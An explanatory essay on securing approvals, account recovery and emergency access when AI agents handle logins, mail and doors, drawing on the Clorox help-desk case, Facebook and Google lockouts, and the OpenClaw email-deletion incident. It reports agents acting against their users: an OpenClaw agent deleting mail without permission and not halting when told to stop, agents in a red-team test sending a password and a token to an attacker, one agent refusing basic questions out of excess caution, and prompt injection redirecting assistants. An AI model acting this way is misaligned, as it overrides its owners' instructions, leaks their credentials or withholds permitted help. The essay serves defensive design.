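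Suppose the director calls the office assistant and asks it to open the records room for the auditors at three o'clock. The assistant turns this into a precise request to unlock that door once, at 15:00, for ten minutes. The door controller sends the request to the director's phone with a fresh challenge. The phone displays the door and the time, and she approves with her PIN. It then signs

σ = Sign(k, c ‖ a),

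where a is the exact action. The controller verifies the signature and unlocks that door at that time. If the assistant has misheard her, she can see the mistake before approving. If a prompt injection makes the assistant change the door afterwards, a changes and the signature no longer matches. SUDP, the research design that ties an approval to one described operation, uses the same principle.

The text on the phone should come from the controller, because an assistant under a stranger's influence could describe a dangerous action as a harmless one. The assistant must also be unable to give the approval itself. NIST requires some authenticators to establish "authentication intent", an explicit response to each request, so that malware cannot use them without the owner's knowledge. An assistant that can operate the director's phone could press a button on the screen, so the approval should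 require a physical button or a PIN that the assistant can't access.

People also approve requests they have not read. NIST no longer accepts a method in which users compared two codes and then tapped to approve, because users tapped without comparing them. Attackers exploited this by sending repeated requests until someone approved one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer the code from one channel to the other. For example, the assistant could read the director a six-digit code from the controller during the call, and she would type it into her phone. If a stranger calls with her cloned voice, her phone shows a request she did not make, and she has no code to enter. The stranger would also have to trick her into entering the code, even though her phone shows which door he wants opened.

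Confirming a spoken order takes time, and people often give orders by voice because their hands or eyes are busy. Confirmation is therefore worth the trouble only for orders that open doors, move money, delete data or send confidential material to someone new.

### The assistant's own recordings

Another reason not to accept a voice as approval is that an assistant that handles the director's calls receives her speech every day. If it keeps the recordings, it may soon hold more of her speech than the journalists needed for their clones. This is an inference from how such an assistant works, and no reported incident is known to have happened this way.

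If the inference is right, anyone who breaks into the assistant's storage could copy her voice. An assistant with access to a speech synthesis tool could also copy it, perhaps because of an injected prompt, and then call her bank. Deleting recordings promptly reduces the risk, but the assistant still receives the audio while she is speaking. The private key on her phone never passes through the call, so the assistant cannot collect it from the call.

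### Who bears the cost

Logging in by voice requires only a phone, while signing a challenge requires a suitable device and the ability to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states made applicants for unemployment benefits upload documents and selfies. According to EPIC and ACLU, people without a camera phone or reliable internet access struggled to claim benefits, and applicants waited for hours in online queues when the automated check failed. The two groups list people with disabilities and rural households among those most affected. These checks happened at enrolment, not login, but a login that depends on a modern phone could exclude many of the same people.

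Jeffrey Walsh, commenting for the Social Security Administration in 2024, noted that the codes in authenticator apps may change too quickly for some people to type. A blind caller or someone with a tremor may have found a spoken phrase much easier. The ban removes that option, so they need an alternative, such as a key with one large button, before the voice login ends.

NIST partly addresses this by requiring agencies that send codes over the phone network to offer alternatives, partly because some areas have poor coverage. It also recommends letting several people register the same device, since families often share a phone. But every alternative gives impostors another way in, and one that is easy to exploit can undo the protection that the signed challenge gives everyone else.

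People also lose devices more often than they lose their voices. Agencies must be able to disable a device as soon as its owner reports it missing, and NIST recommends that they encourage people to keep at least two means of logging in. The director could register both her phone and a hardware key, and use either one if she loses the other. If she loses both, she has to prove her identity another way, often to someone at a help desk who has never met her.

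## Clorox, 2023: passwords reset by a help desk without checks

On 11 August 2023, someone phoned the service desk of Clorox, a US maker of cleaning products, and claimed to be an employee who could not log in. Clorox says the worker who answered reset the employee's passwords without checking who was calling, and that the resulting attack cost the company $380 million.

The reported allegations don't involve AI, but the case matters for AI agents because an intruder who takes over the director's account through a help desk can then give orders to her AI assistant. A company can also put an AI agent on the help desk.

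Most of what is known about the calls comes from Clorox. On 22 July 2025, the company sued Cognizant, the contractor that had run its service desk since 2013, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*. The complaint includes partial transcripts of three calls, but no court has yet decided whether Clorox's account is true.

### The alleged calls

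The caller first asked for a new password for Okta, the service that managed Clorox employees' logins. The Record reports that the help desk worker told the caller to connect to Clorox's virtual private network, an encrypted link into the company's systems. When the caller had no password for that either, the worker replied, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?", according to the transcript in Insurance Journal (2025).

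The worker allegedly reset both passwords. When the caller said the Microsoft second factor was not working, the worker reset that too. Over several calls, Cognizant's staff also reset the second factor for Okta, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the complaint.

The intruder called again the same day. According to Slashdot's *After $380 Million Hack, Clorox Sues Its 'Service Desk' Vendor*, which quotes Ars Technica, the intruder had used the first account to find a more trusted employee, who worked in IT security. The intruder then posed as that employee and made the same requests.

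Clorox says it had given Cognizant a simple procedure for password reset calls. Staff were supposed to send the caller to a self-service tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and a username. After any reset, they had to email a confirmation to the employee and the manager. The complaint alleges that they did none of this, according to Cognitive Business News' *Clorox sues IT provider Cognizant for 380 million USD over 2023 cyberattack*. Clorox had asked for an update to the procedure in February 2023, and Cognizant's service desk lead allegedly confirmed it with the words "Educated the team". CISO2CISO reports that the complaint calls this confirmation "a blatant lie".

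The alleged caller did not have to answer the fallback questions, but a well-prepared impostor might have been able to. Many people can find out who an employee's manager is, and usernames often resemble email addresses.

### Cognizant's answer and the state of the case

About $50 million of the $380 million Clorox claims is for remedial work, according to Satter, who covered the lawsuit for Reuters. The other losses include lost sales and damage to Clorox's reputation, according to CPO Magazine. Clorox also wants punitive damages, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), which attributes the attack to the criminal group Scattered Spider.

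Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had "reasonably performed". It also called Clorox's cybersecurity inept. This reply concerns who was responsible for security and does not address what the staff said on the phone. Clorox also blames Cognizant for responding poorly to the attack once it began.

The complaint alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

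The 2013 contract capped damages, but the cap did not cover gross negligence. The law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains that the court therefore declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage. The court also regarded resetting credentials as a critical security function rather than a low-level administrative task. The ruling lets Clorox try to prove its case but does not establish that the calls happened as alleged. No verdict or settlement is known as of October 2026.

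### Recovery is another way to log in

Account recovery lets people back in after they lose a password or device. For an intruder, it is an alternative to the login page. Let p be the chance of getting in through the login page and r the chance of getting in through recovery. If the two are independent, an intruder who tries both succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p is one in 1,000 and r is one in 20, P is about 5.1%. If the company spends heavily on better logins and reduces p to one in a million, P falls only to 5.0%. If it instead halves r, the risk from recovery, P falls to 2.6%.

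An impostor can also hang up and try another member of staff. If each call has a one in 20 chance of success, 14 independent calls give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds, unless the help desk counts failed attempts on the account across all calls.

If a help desk resets both the password and the second factor after one phone conversation, an attacker can get past both just by sounding convincing, which a cloned voice makes easier.

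### NIST's requirements for account recovery

The NIST guideline that bans voice comparison also covers account recovery. It appeared two years after the intrusion, so it is useful here only for comparison. Temoshok and colleagues do not count a forgotten password as recovery if the user can still log in another way and add a new one. The caller at Clorox allegedly had neither a password nor a working second factor, so the request counts as recovery.

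| Recovery method | How it works | What the caller would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The service issues a random code of at least 64 bits at enrolment. The user keeps it offline, for example on paper, and it works once. | The employee's own copy |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends at least six digits to an address it has already verified. The code lasts ten minutes by text or phone call and 24 hours by email. | Access to the employee's phone or mailbox |
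| Recovery contact | A trusted person whom the user chose beforehand receives the code and passes it on. The code may last an extra 24 hours. | That person's cooperation |
| Repeated identity proofing | The user repeats enough of the original identity check to match its level. | Convincing evidence of the employee's identity |

One code is enough for an account with single-factor login. An account with two factors requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor that still works, or repeated identity proofing. If an account has the strongest login and the strictest identity proofing, the service must compare the person with a biometric sample it took at the original, in-person check.

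NIST also lets a service add its own recovery method, such as a conversation with support staff, if the service documents a risk analysis. But NIST does not list such a conversation among the proofs that are sufficient to recover a two-factor account.

The service must also notify the account holder of every recovery and explain how to dispute it. It must support at least two notification addresses, and normally sends the notice to every address on file except postal ones.

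### Which requirements would have stopped the caller

The rule for two-factor accounts would have stopped the caller in the transcripts, who apparently offered no proof. A more capable impostor might phone the employee, pretend to be the help desk and ask for the code. Temoshok and colleagues also describe attackers who persuade a mobile operator to redirect the victim's number. If codes from two different methods are required, the impostor usually has to carry out two separate deceptions.

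Notifying the real employee of the first reset might have prevented the second. If the employee had reported it within minutes, the help desk could have suspended the account before the intruder found someone in IT security to impersonate.

Clorox's procedure also required email notices to the employee and the manager. The employee's notice was probably less useful, because an intruder who has just taken over someone's login may be able to read and delete that person's email. A text message to the employee's phone would have been safer.

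According to Clorox, Cognizant's staff skipped a procedure that already existed, so they could have skipped NIST's as well. The reset software should therefore verify the codes itself and block any reset without them. If one worker could replace passwords and second factors without proof of the caller's identity, the reset system was badly designed, whichever company is liable.

### An AI agent at the help desk

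An AI agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and a company can build it to follow the same procedure on every call. How reliably it does so depends on where the check takes place.

If the agent has a tool that can reset any account and instructions to verify callers first, an impostor can get a reset by convincing the agent that a colleague has already verified the impostor's identity, or that an emergency justifies an exception. The alleged arrangement at Clorox had the same weakness, with a worker in place of the language model.

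If the tool instead requires two recovery codes and verifies them itself, the impostor gains nothing by persuading the agent. The agent can still help, for example by explaining where to find a saved code.

A check that exists only in the instructions may fail more often with an AI agent than with people. Every caller reaches the same model, so a story that fools it once will probably work again, whereas a different human employee might not believe it. An impostor can also automate the conversations and try thousands of variations.

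In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026) tested how OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, handled credentials when run with several language models. Both work for Okta, which sells controls for AI agents and makes the login service involved in the Clorox case.

In one test, Kirk and Daly told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT help desk administrator. It retrieved a Wi-Fi password from the computer's password store and sent it to an attacker through the messaging app Telegram. The agent needed no further approval because the user had set the store to "always allow" access to certain items. It disclosed a password but did not reset an account. Kirk and Daly report individual demonstrations without success rates, so the test shows that an AI help desk can fail this way, but not how often it would.

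Another of their tests suggests why a help desk needs a record outside the conversation. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that displaying a token in Telegram would be a security risk, and displayed it on the computer's screen instead. After a restart it had no record of doing so, and when asked for a screenshot it sent one with the token visible. Similarly, an impostor refused by an AI help desk could start a new conversation with an agent that has no record of the refusal. The reset software should log refused requests and check the log when a new request arrives.

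Making the model more suspicious helps only up to a point. Kirk and Daly found that agents running on Claude models often noticed suspicious requests and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. But one agent became so cautious that it refused to answer even basic questions until the testers reminded it that the information was already public. At a help desk, that much caution would keep genuine employees out of their accounts. Another agent handed over a token for a test mailbox, then immediately told the user to revoke it.

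Kirk and Daly conclude that companies should limit what an agent can access, as a credential broker does. The conclusion suits Okta's business, but the Wi-Fi test supports it. An AI help desk does not need to see new passwords, because the reset software can let employees choose their own on a page the agent cannot read.

### A reset that the agent can start but not complete

A safer design lets the agent open a reset request and leaves the rest to ordinary software and people. NIST mentions that recovery may involve long waits, but its recovery section sets no minimum delay and does not require a second approver, so the following design is stricter:

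1. The agent opens a request for the account. It has no permission to change a password, a second factor or a contact address.
2. The reset software notifies the employee at every address already on file, and also notifies the manager. Either can cancel the request.
3. The caller enters two recovery codes on a page that the agent cannot read.
4. The software waits for a fixed period.
5. If the account has special privileges, a second person approves the request on their own device.
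6. The software ends all existing sessions, and the employee registers a new password and second factor.

The delay in step 4 gives the real employee time to object. Suppose she has a 50% chance of reading the notice in any given working hour. After four working hours, the chance that she has not seen it is one in 16. If her manager is equally likely to read it, the chance that neither has seen it is one in 256.

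The software should count the delay in working hours. The calls to Clorox took place on a Friday, so a 24-hour delay would have ended on Saturday, when many people don't read their work messages. Notifying the manager also helps if the caller is impersonating an employee who is on holiday.

The second approver has to be independent of the request. Someone whose own account has just been recovered should not be able to approve another recovery, because an intruder could take over one account and use it to approve the next. The Clorox intruder allegedly took a similar route, moving from an ordinary employee's account to that of someone in IT security. Another AI agent running on the same model is also a poor second approver, because the argument that persuaded the first agent would probably persuade it too. A human approver also provides some protection against dishonest support staff, a threat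 NIST lists.

Changes to contact details need the same protection. Otherwise an impostor could ask the agent to update a phone number and then have the recovery code sent there. Codes should not be sent to new contact details until several days after the employee has been notified of the change.

The agent can have more freedom to suspend an account than to restore one. Temoshok and colleagues observe that leaving a compromised login method active usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake, and they require only one authentication factor from someone reporting a loss. The agent should require that factor too and limit how many accounts it suspends, because otherwise a malicious caller could lock out the whole staff.

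If a company handles 1,000 resets a year and each four-hour delay wastes four hours of work at $60 an hour, the delays cost $240,000 a year. If an attack would cost the $380 million that Clorox claims, the delay pays for itself by preventing one attack in about 1,600 years. Based on the remedial costs alone, about $49 million, it has to prevent one in about 200 years. A company can reduce the cost by delaying only resets for privileged accounts and requests with weak evidence.

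The design also requires the reset software, the notices and the approver's own login to work. If the company's whole login system fails, the approver may be locked out too.

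## Facebook 2021 and Google 2012: locked out by their own systems

A lockout occurs when legitimate operators cannot get into their own systems or buildings. A faulty command cut Facebook off from its own network on 4 October 2021, and a rush of ordinary users took down Google's internal password store on 27 September 2012. Neither failure involved an attacker or an AI agent. In both cases, the engineers needed the broken system in order to repair it. A company that lets an AI agent run its logins, mail or doors could face the same problem when it has to shut the agent out.

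### Facebook's six hours

In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk from inside Facebook, Richard (2022) says the outage lasted about six hours. The company published its explanation the day after the outage (Facebook, 2021).

A private fibre network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection instead. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company declined to tell Communications of the ACM more about the tool.

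A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers advertise their location to the rest of the internet and withdraw the advertisement if they cannot reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But with the whole backbone down, every site withdrew at once, and the rest of the internet could not find the DNS servers even though they were still running.

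The engineers could not reach the data centres remotely, because their usual access ran over the failed network. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the tools they used to investigate outages. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate network for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was also down, and the company does not explain why. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but this took time because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access.

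Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage* (2021) adds that employees were locked out of their offices because their digital badges stopped working. Facebook's account does not mention badges and attributes the delay at the data centres to their security procedures, so it is unclear whether the badge failure slowed the repair. Facebook also said, in a statement quoted in The ISP Column (2021), that it had found no malicious activity and no evidence of compromised user data.

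### Google's power drill

The Google failure, described in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), began when the company's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on its commuter buses had changed. The new password was in an internal password manager, which Google had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. The rush of employees looking it up overloaded the service. The main copy stopped responding, the system diverted the traffic to a second copy, and that failed in the same way. The engineer on call had never handled an outage of this service, because it had not had one in its five years.

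A restart required a smart card for a hardware security module, a device that guards encryption keys. Google kept these cards in safes at several offices. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Another colleague, in California, had memorised the combination of the safe there and took out a card, but the service still did not start. The engineers in Australia then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and the cards inside produced the same error. The team took another hour to realise that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. They turned the card over, and the service started.

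### How to find a circular dependency

In the two chains below, each arrow means "needs":

- Facebook: repairing the backbone → internal tools → DNS → the backbone
- Google: restarting the password manager → a smart card → the combination of a safe → the password manager

Each dependency made sense when someone added it. A password manager is a natural place to store a safe's combination, and an internet company's internal tools naturally use DNS. Someone would have to trace every dependency to see that they form a circle, and few people have a reason to do that while everything works.

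A company can look for such circles on paper. It lists everything that would still be available with all its computers off, such as people, mechanical keys, printed pages and outside phone lines. It then adds any system it could start using only what is already on the list, and repeats this until nothing more can be added. Any system still missing from the list cannot be restarted. On Google's list, the Californian's memory gave access to a card, and the card gave access to the password manager. If that person had been on a plane, the drill would have been the only option.

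The list has to include knowledge of how to use the equipment. The card from California was valid, so the drilling was unnecessary. A printed sheet showing which way up to insert the card would have saved at least two hours.

*High Availability in the Internal Google Key Management System (KMS)* (Kanagala, Möller and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google protects the keys that encrypt its stored data. Millions of storage systems depend on keys in tens of thousands of key servers, which depend in turn on a master key that hundreds of machines hold in memory. Google also keeps a backup of the master key on hardware devices in a few physical safes, so recovering it does not depend on a server unless the combination to the safe is stored on one.

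### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is an emergency route into a system, used only when normal access fails. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. The route must not depend on anything that might have failed along with normal access, starting with the login system.

Microsoft recommends that customers of Entra, its login service, create two or more emergency accounts and use them only when ordinary administrator accounts don't work. Many companies have Entra rely on their own login server. Microsoft's *Create and manage emergency access accounts* tells them to keep emergency accounts in the cloud, in case the link to that server breaks. Joyner, McCune and colleagues write in *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of the Google book, that emergency credentials cannot come from single sign-on, the service that lets employees log in once for everything.

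Emergency credentials also have to last longer than ordinary ones. Joyner and colleagues call a short-lived credential a "time bomb" if the outage outlasts it. Suppose that a company issues a new emergency credential every 24 hours and each one is valid for 24 hours. If a six-hour outage begins at a random moment and stops new credentials from being issued, there is a one in four chance that the current one expires before the outage ends. To be safe, the lifetime has to be at least

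T + D,

where T is the time between issues and D the longest outage the company plans for. Here that is 30 hours. A stolen credential then also works for up to 30 hours, which is the price of the longer lifetime.

The emergency route needs its own network and its own means of communication. In another Google outage, a configuration change crashed externally facing systems almost simultaneously, along with many internal applications. Google's *Emergency Response* describes how some on-call engineers moved to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. These rooms gave Google the kind of separate route that failed at Facebook. For communication, Joyner and colleagues advise a chat service with as few dependencies as possible. A separate service is also useful in case an intruder is reading the usual chat. Conference calls are an alternative, but many phone systems now run over the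 internet and may fail with it.

The instructions should be on paper, next to the credentials. They should list the people to call, with phone numbers, and explain each step for someone who has never done it. Joyner and colleagues warn that an emergency route may be useless even if the technology works, because the people using it are under stress and hardly know the tools. They recommend keeping emergency procedures as close as possible to normal ones.

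Any use of the route should set off an alarm. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* calls for high-priority alerts on every sign-in, password change or role change, and for a review after each use. It also recommends new credentials every 90 days and whenever the staff changes. A company should also replace them after each use, because someone has seen the password and may have typed it on a computer that an intruder was watching.

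Without drills, nobody knows whether any of this works. Microsoft recommends a test every quarter, and Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities, recommends one every 30 to 90 days. A fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for 45 days on average if tests are 90 days apart, and 15 days if they are 30 days apart. In one drill, Google had engineers try to get into its networks while the usual access control services were unavailable. The security team confirmed that the right alarm went off and that the access request was legitimate.

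Facebook had run drills for years in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the entire backbone. The drills still helped a great deal once the engineers were inside, because they had practised bringing services back under load.

### When an attacker uses the emergency route

An emergency account is a valuable target because, according to Microsoft, it must be able to bypass standard access controls and usually has the highest administrator role. A thief who gets its password may therefore avoid most of the checks that apply to everyone else. Joyner and colleagues warn against "special" accounts for senior employees that are exempt from revocation, since an attacker who takes over one may make the whole revocation system useless.

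Microsoft's advice shows how hard it is to limit the exceptions. *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from multi-factor authentication, so that it works when the second-factor service is down. Microsoft has since begun to require a second factor from all users. When a customer, Christopher (2024), asked on the company's forum what to do about his emergency account, a volunteer moderator recommended a hardware key. This is the better solution because a hardware key signs a fresh challenge and doesn't depend on a phone network, so the login can be both secure and reliable.

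An attacker can also cause the emergency. Joyner and colleagues imagine a database that records which credentials a company has revoked. To avoid a lockout when the database is unreachable, servers may "fail open" and accept any credential with a valid signature. An intruder can then use a revoked credential for as long as they can keep the network around the database overloaded. Joyner and colleagues prefer to give every server a local copy of the revocation list. The copy may be slightly out of date, but an attacker can't erase it by cutting a connection.

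Revocation can also lock people out. An intruder who controls the revocation list could add every valid credential in the company to it. Joyner and colleagues describe a simple safeguard in which each server refuses any update that would revoke its own credentials. If the intruder revokes everything, every server ignores the update. The intruder can do the most damage by revoking half of the servers, and the other half keep working.

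Some safeguards on emergency access can make it depend again on the systems that have failed. Jisc suggests allowing emergency sign-ins only from trusted network addresses, where feasible. That keeps out most thieves, but if all the trusted addresses are in the head office, a failure of the office network also blocks the emergency account, so at least one should be elsewhere. Similarly, alarms sent only by company email reach nobody during a mail outage.

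Santosh Janardhan, the listed author of the 2021 account from Facebook's parent company, Meta, argues that the measures that slowed his engineers were justified because much better security every day is worth a slower recovery from a rare event. This is persuasive for the locked buildings and hardened routers, since a data centre that engineers can enter quickly in a crisis is also easier for an impostor to enter. It does not excuse the failure of the out-of-band network, because a backup that fails together with the main network slows the repair without keeping anyone out.

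### Splitting a recovery key among several people

Companies often divide the emergency credential because a single holder may be ill, asleep or dishonest. An older copy of Microsoft's guidance describes the usual practice of writing a password in two or three parts on separate sheets of paper and keeping them in fireproof safes at different locations. But losing one sheet makes the password useless, and a thief who finds half of a 16-character password has only eight characters left to guess.

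A threshold scheme avoids both. The company gives a share of the key to each of five custodians, and any three of them can reconstruct it. The best-known method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x².

The custodians receive f(1) = 12, f(2) = 23, f(3) = 40, f(4) = 63 and f(5) = 92. Any three can work out the curve and find f(0), which is the key. The first three custodians would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two custodians cannot find the key, because a parabola through their points can cross the vertical axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a fixed prime, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

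The choice of three is a compromise. Suppose that, when the company needs the key, each custodian is reachable with probability 0.9, and that an attacker has compromised each one with probability 0.05, all independently. If q is the probability for one custodian, the chance that it holds for at least k of the five is

P(k) = Σ C(5, i) qⁱ (1 − q)⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five. For recovery with three custodians, the terms are 0.0729 for exactly three reachable, 0.3281 for four and 0.5905 for all five, which add up to 99.1%.

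| Custodians needed | The company can recover | An attacker can get the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

If one of the five custodians is enough, the company can almost always recover, but an attacker has more than a one in five chance of getting the key. If all five are needed, theft is very unlikely, but the company is locked out in 41% of emergencies. If three are needed, recovery fails in about one in 117 emergencies and the attacker succeeds in about one in 860 cases.

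Requiring four of the five custodians instead of three is safer for some companies. It blocks recovery when exactly three custodians are reachable, which has a probability of 7.3%, and prevents theft when exactly three are compromised, which has a probability of 0.11%. A company that is certain to need the key should therefore require four only if a theft would do at least about 65 times as much harm as a failed recovery. If the chance of needing the key is only 10%, a factor of about 6.5 is enough. A key that only reopens the mail system probably does not meet that condition, but one that controls every account in a bank might.

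These figures depend heavily on custodians failing independently. If there is a 2% chance that all five are unreachable at once, for example because their numbers are stored only in the company's directory, the chance that a three-of-five recovery fails rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. If there is a 1% chance that one attack compromises all five, perhaps because they keep their shares in the same password manager, the risk of theft rises almost tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. Google had placed its smart cards in different offices, yet a single failure made the combination of the Australian safe unavailable, and might have done the same in California. Custodians should differ in where they live, how the company contacts them and where they store their shares.

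### Locking out an AI system that runs accounts, mail and doors

The advice from Microsoft, Google and Jisc concerns human administrators and ordinary failures. Applying it to AI systems, as this section does, is an inference from the two outages.

Suppose that the director's firm has grown and her assistant has become its administrator. It creates accounts, sorts everyone's mail and manages the door permissions. One morning it starts giving strangers access to the building, and the director orders a lockdown, which suspends all the assistant's permissions at once. The firm then discovers this chain:

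- Ending the lockdown → an administrator's login → a reset of that login → the assistant

The login needs a reset because the assistant changed it the night before, and the assistant has handled resets for a year. The message asking for help goes to a mailbox that the assistant sorts. Somebody could repair the account system directly from the server room, but the assistant controls the door. People made the assistant indispensable without planning to, by giving it one convenient task after another.

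The firm can avoid this by running the paper exercise with the assistant crossed off the list. At least two people must be able to log in, reach each other and enter the server room without it. They need phone numbers on paper, a mechanical key (which also helps in a power cut), and emergency accounts that the assistant cannot view, change or delete under any role it can give itself. If it can make itself a top-level administrator, it can probably delete those accounts too.

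The alarms need the same separation. When somebody uses an emergency account, an alert should go to people's phones through a service the assistant does not manage. Otherwise an assistant under a stranger's influence could use the account and suppress the alert. The assistant should not hold any share of the recovery key, choose the custodians or keep their contact details.

The lockdown command can itself be dangerous, because an attacker who triggers it could cut off access to a hospital's mail and doors without stealing anything. Joyner and colleagues' safeguard for revocation lists suggests a remedy. Before the command takes effect, ordinary software checks that at least two emergency accounts will still work afterwards, and blocks any part of the lockdown that would disable them. It should never block part of a lockdown to preserve the assistant's own access.

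### New credentials before the assistant returns

Before people who have regained control switch the assistant back on, they should assume that somebody else has copied its credentials, even if its behaviour has been explained. Salesloft risked restoring access too early when it asked customers to reconnect Drift before investigators had cleared it.

The firm should cancel every password, key and token the assistant held, then wait until the longest-lived access token has expired, because some services will accept a cancelled token until it expires. After that, it should issue new credentials, with narrower scopes where possible, and deliver them without using the old mailbox or machine.

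An assistant that administers identities can also leave behind access that does not depend on its own credentials. It may have created accounts, added a phone number to somebody's profile, set a rule that forwards mail outside the firm or given a visitor a door code that never expires. Replacing the assistant's token does not undo any of these changes. Joyner and colleagues recommend keeping a precise record of a system's intended state, so that software can compare it with the actual state and list the differences. For the assistant, this record would list the intended accounts, mail rules and door permissions, and it would be stored where the assistant cannot edit it. A person would then review each difference.

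Restoring yesterday's backup is quicker but riskier. Joyner and colleagues point out that going back to an older version can reopen a security hole that someone had already closed. A backup of the account system may likewise contain the credentials the firm has just revoked, or the strangers' door permissions.

### Restoring access in stages

Facebook's engineers increased the load gradually as they brought the services back. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring that load suddenly could have endangered everything from the electrical systems to the caches, which store frequently used data. The services returned without another general failure.

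An AI administrator does not draw megawatts from one office, but it too returns to a backlog. After two days of lockdown, the assistant might find 3,000 unread messages and 40 requests to open doors. Some will be out of date, and one may contain the text that misled it in the first place. The firm should cancel every pending request and have people submit again what they still need. It can then return the assistant's permissions in an order that leaves the hardest actions to undo until last:

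| Stage | What the assistant may do | What staff confirm before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People take over | Nothing | They can log in, send mail and open doors without it |
| 2. Repair | Nothing | They have reviewed its changes and replaced its credentials |
| 3. Reading | Read new mail and door logs, and propose actions | Its proposals match what they would have done |
| 4. Small changes | Sort mail and book visits | They can explain every action in the log |
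| 5. Accounts and doors | Prepare changes that a person approves on a separate device | No date: the approval stays in place |

A stage should last long enough to include the kind of work that went wrong. If the assistant failed when handling visitors, the firm learns very little from three days without a visitor. It can test the assistant with an invented visitor, as Facebook tests its data centres by taking them offline.

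Staff should also be able to return to an earlier stage with one command, using accounts the assistant does not manage. Before stage 3, when the assistant starts reading mail again, they should replace the emergency credentials they used on the first morning, because someone may have emailed a password during the confusion.

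## Stopping an agent that is already at work

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that an AI agent was deleting her email and that she could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, the open-source program that Kirk and Daly tested, and it was running on her Mac mini. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot.

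Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The screenshot shows it running commands to clear out old mail in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She ran to the computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which she told the agent she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

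Everything known about the incident comes from Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) acknowledges that the story may not be real. But Yue, an alignment director, had little reason to invent a story in which she made what she called a "rookie mistake". The size of the loss is less certain, because the figure of "hundreds of emails" comes from the agent's reply and includes messages that the agent only archived.

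Yue blamed the lost instruction on compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the agent program replaces the older text with a summary, which can leave out details. The window holds everything the agent reads as well as the conversation, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains, so a large inbox fills it quickly. Yue's instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but she says compaction dropped it when the agent worked on her real one.

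This is plausible, but it may not be the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she told another user that she might have missed one. When Yue asked the agent about her instruction, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. That is weak evidence against compaction, because her question had repeated the instruction.

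The agent then wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but the PocketOS agent apparently had its safety rules in its context and broke them anyway.

### Stopping the agent from outside the model

A stop message sent to a model works only if the agent program passes it on, the model finishes its current step, and the model then complies. Yue's posts do not show which of these failed. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message sent during a run now by default guides the agent "at the next model boundary", meaning between steps, though the default may have been different in February. If one step is a command that loops through an entire inbox, a message that waits for it to finish may arrive too late.

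The program around OpenClaw's model also recognises certain stop phrases and can abort the run without going through the model. Other users told Yue that "stop" would have worked. PC Gamer points out that she tried several variations but never the word alone. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). The version number matches the date of the day after Yue's post, but the release notes do not mention her, so any connection is a guess.

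All three of her messages are now on the list, but "Stop deleting my mail" is not, so it would presumably still go to the model as an ordinary message. Exact matching keeps a message like "stop the newsletter" from aborting the whole run. But an owner watching her mail disappear should not have to guess the right wording, and a stop button would be better.

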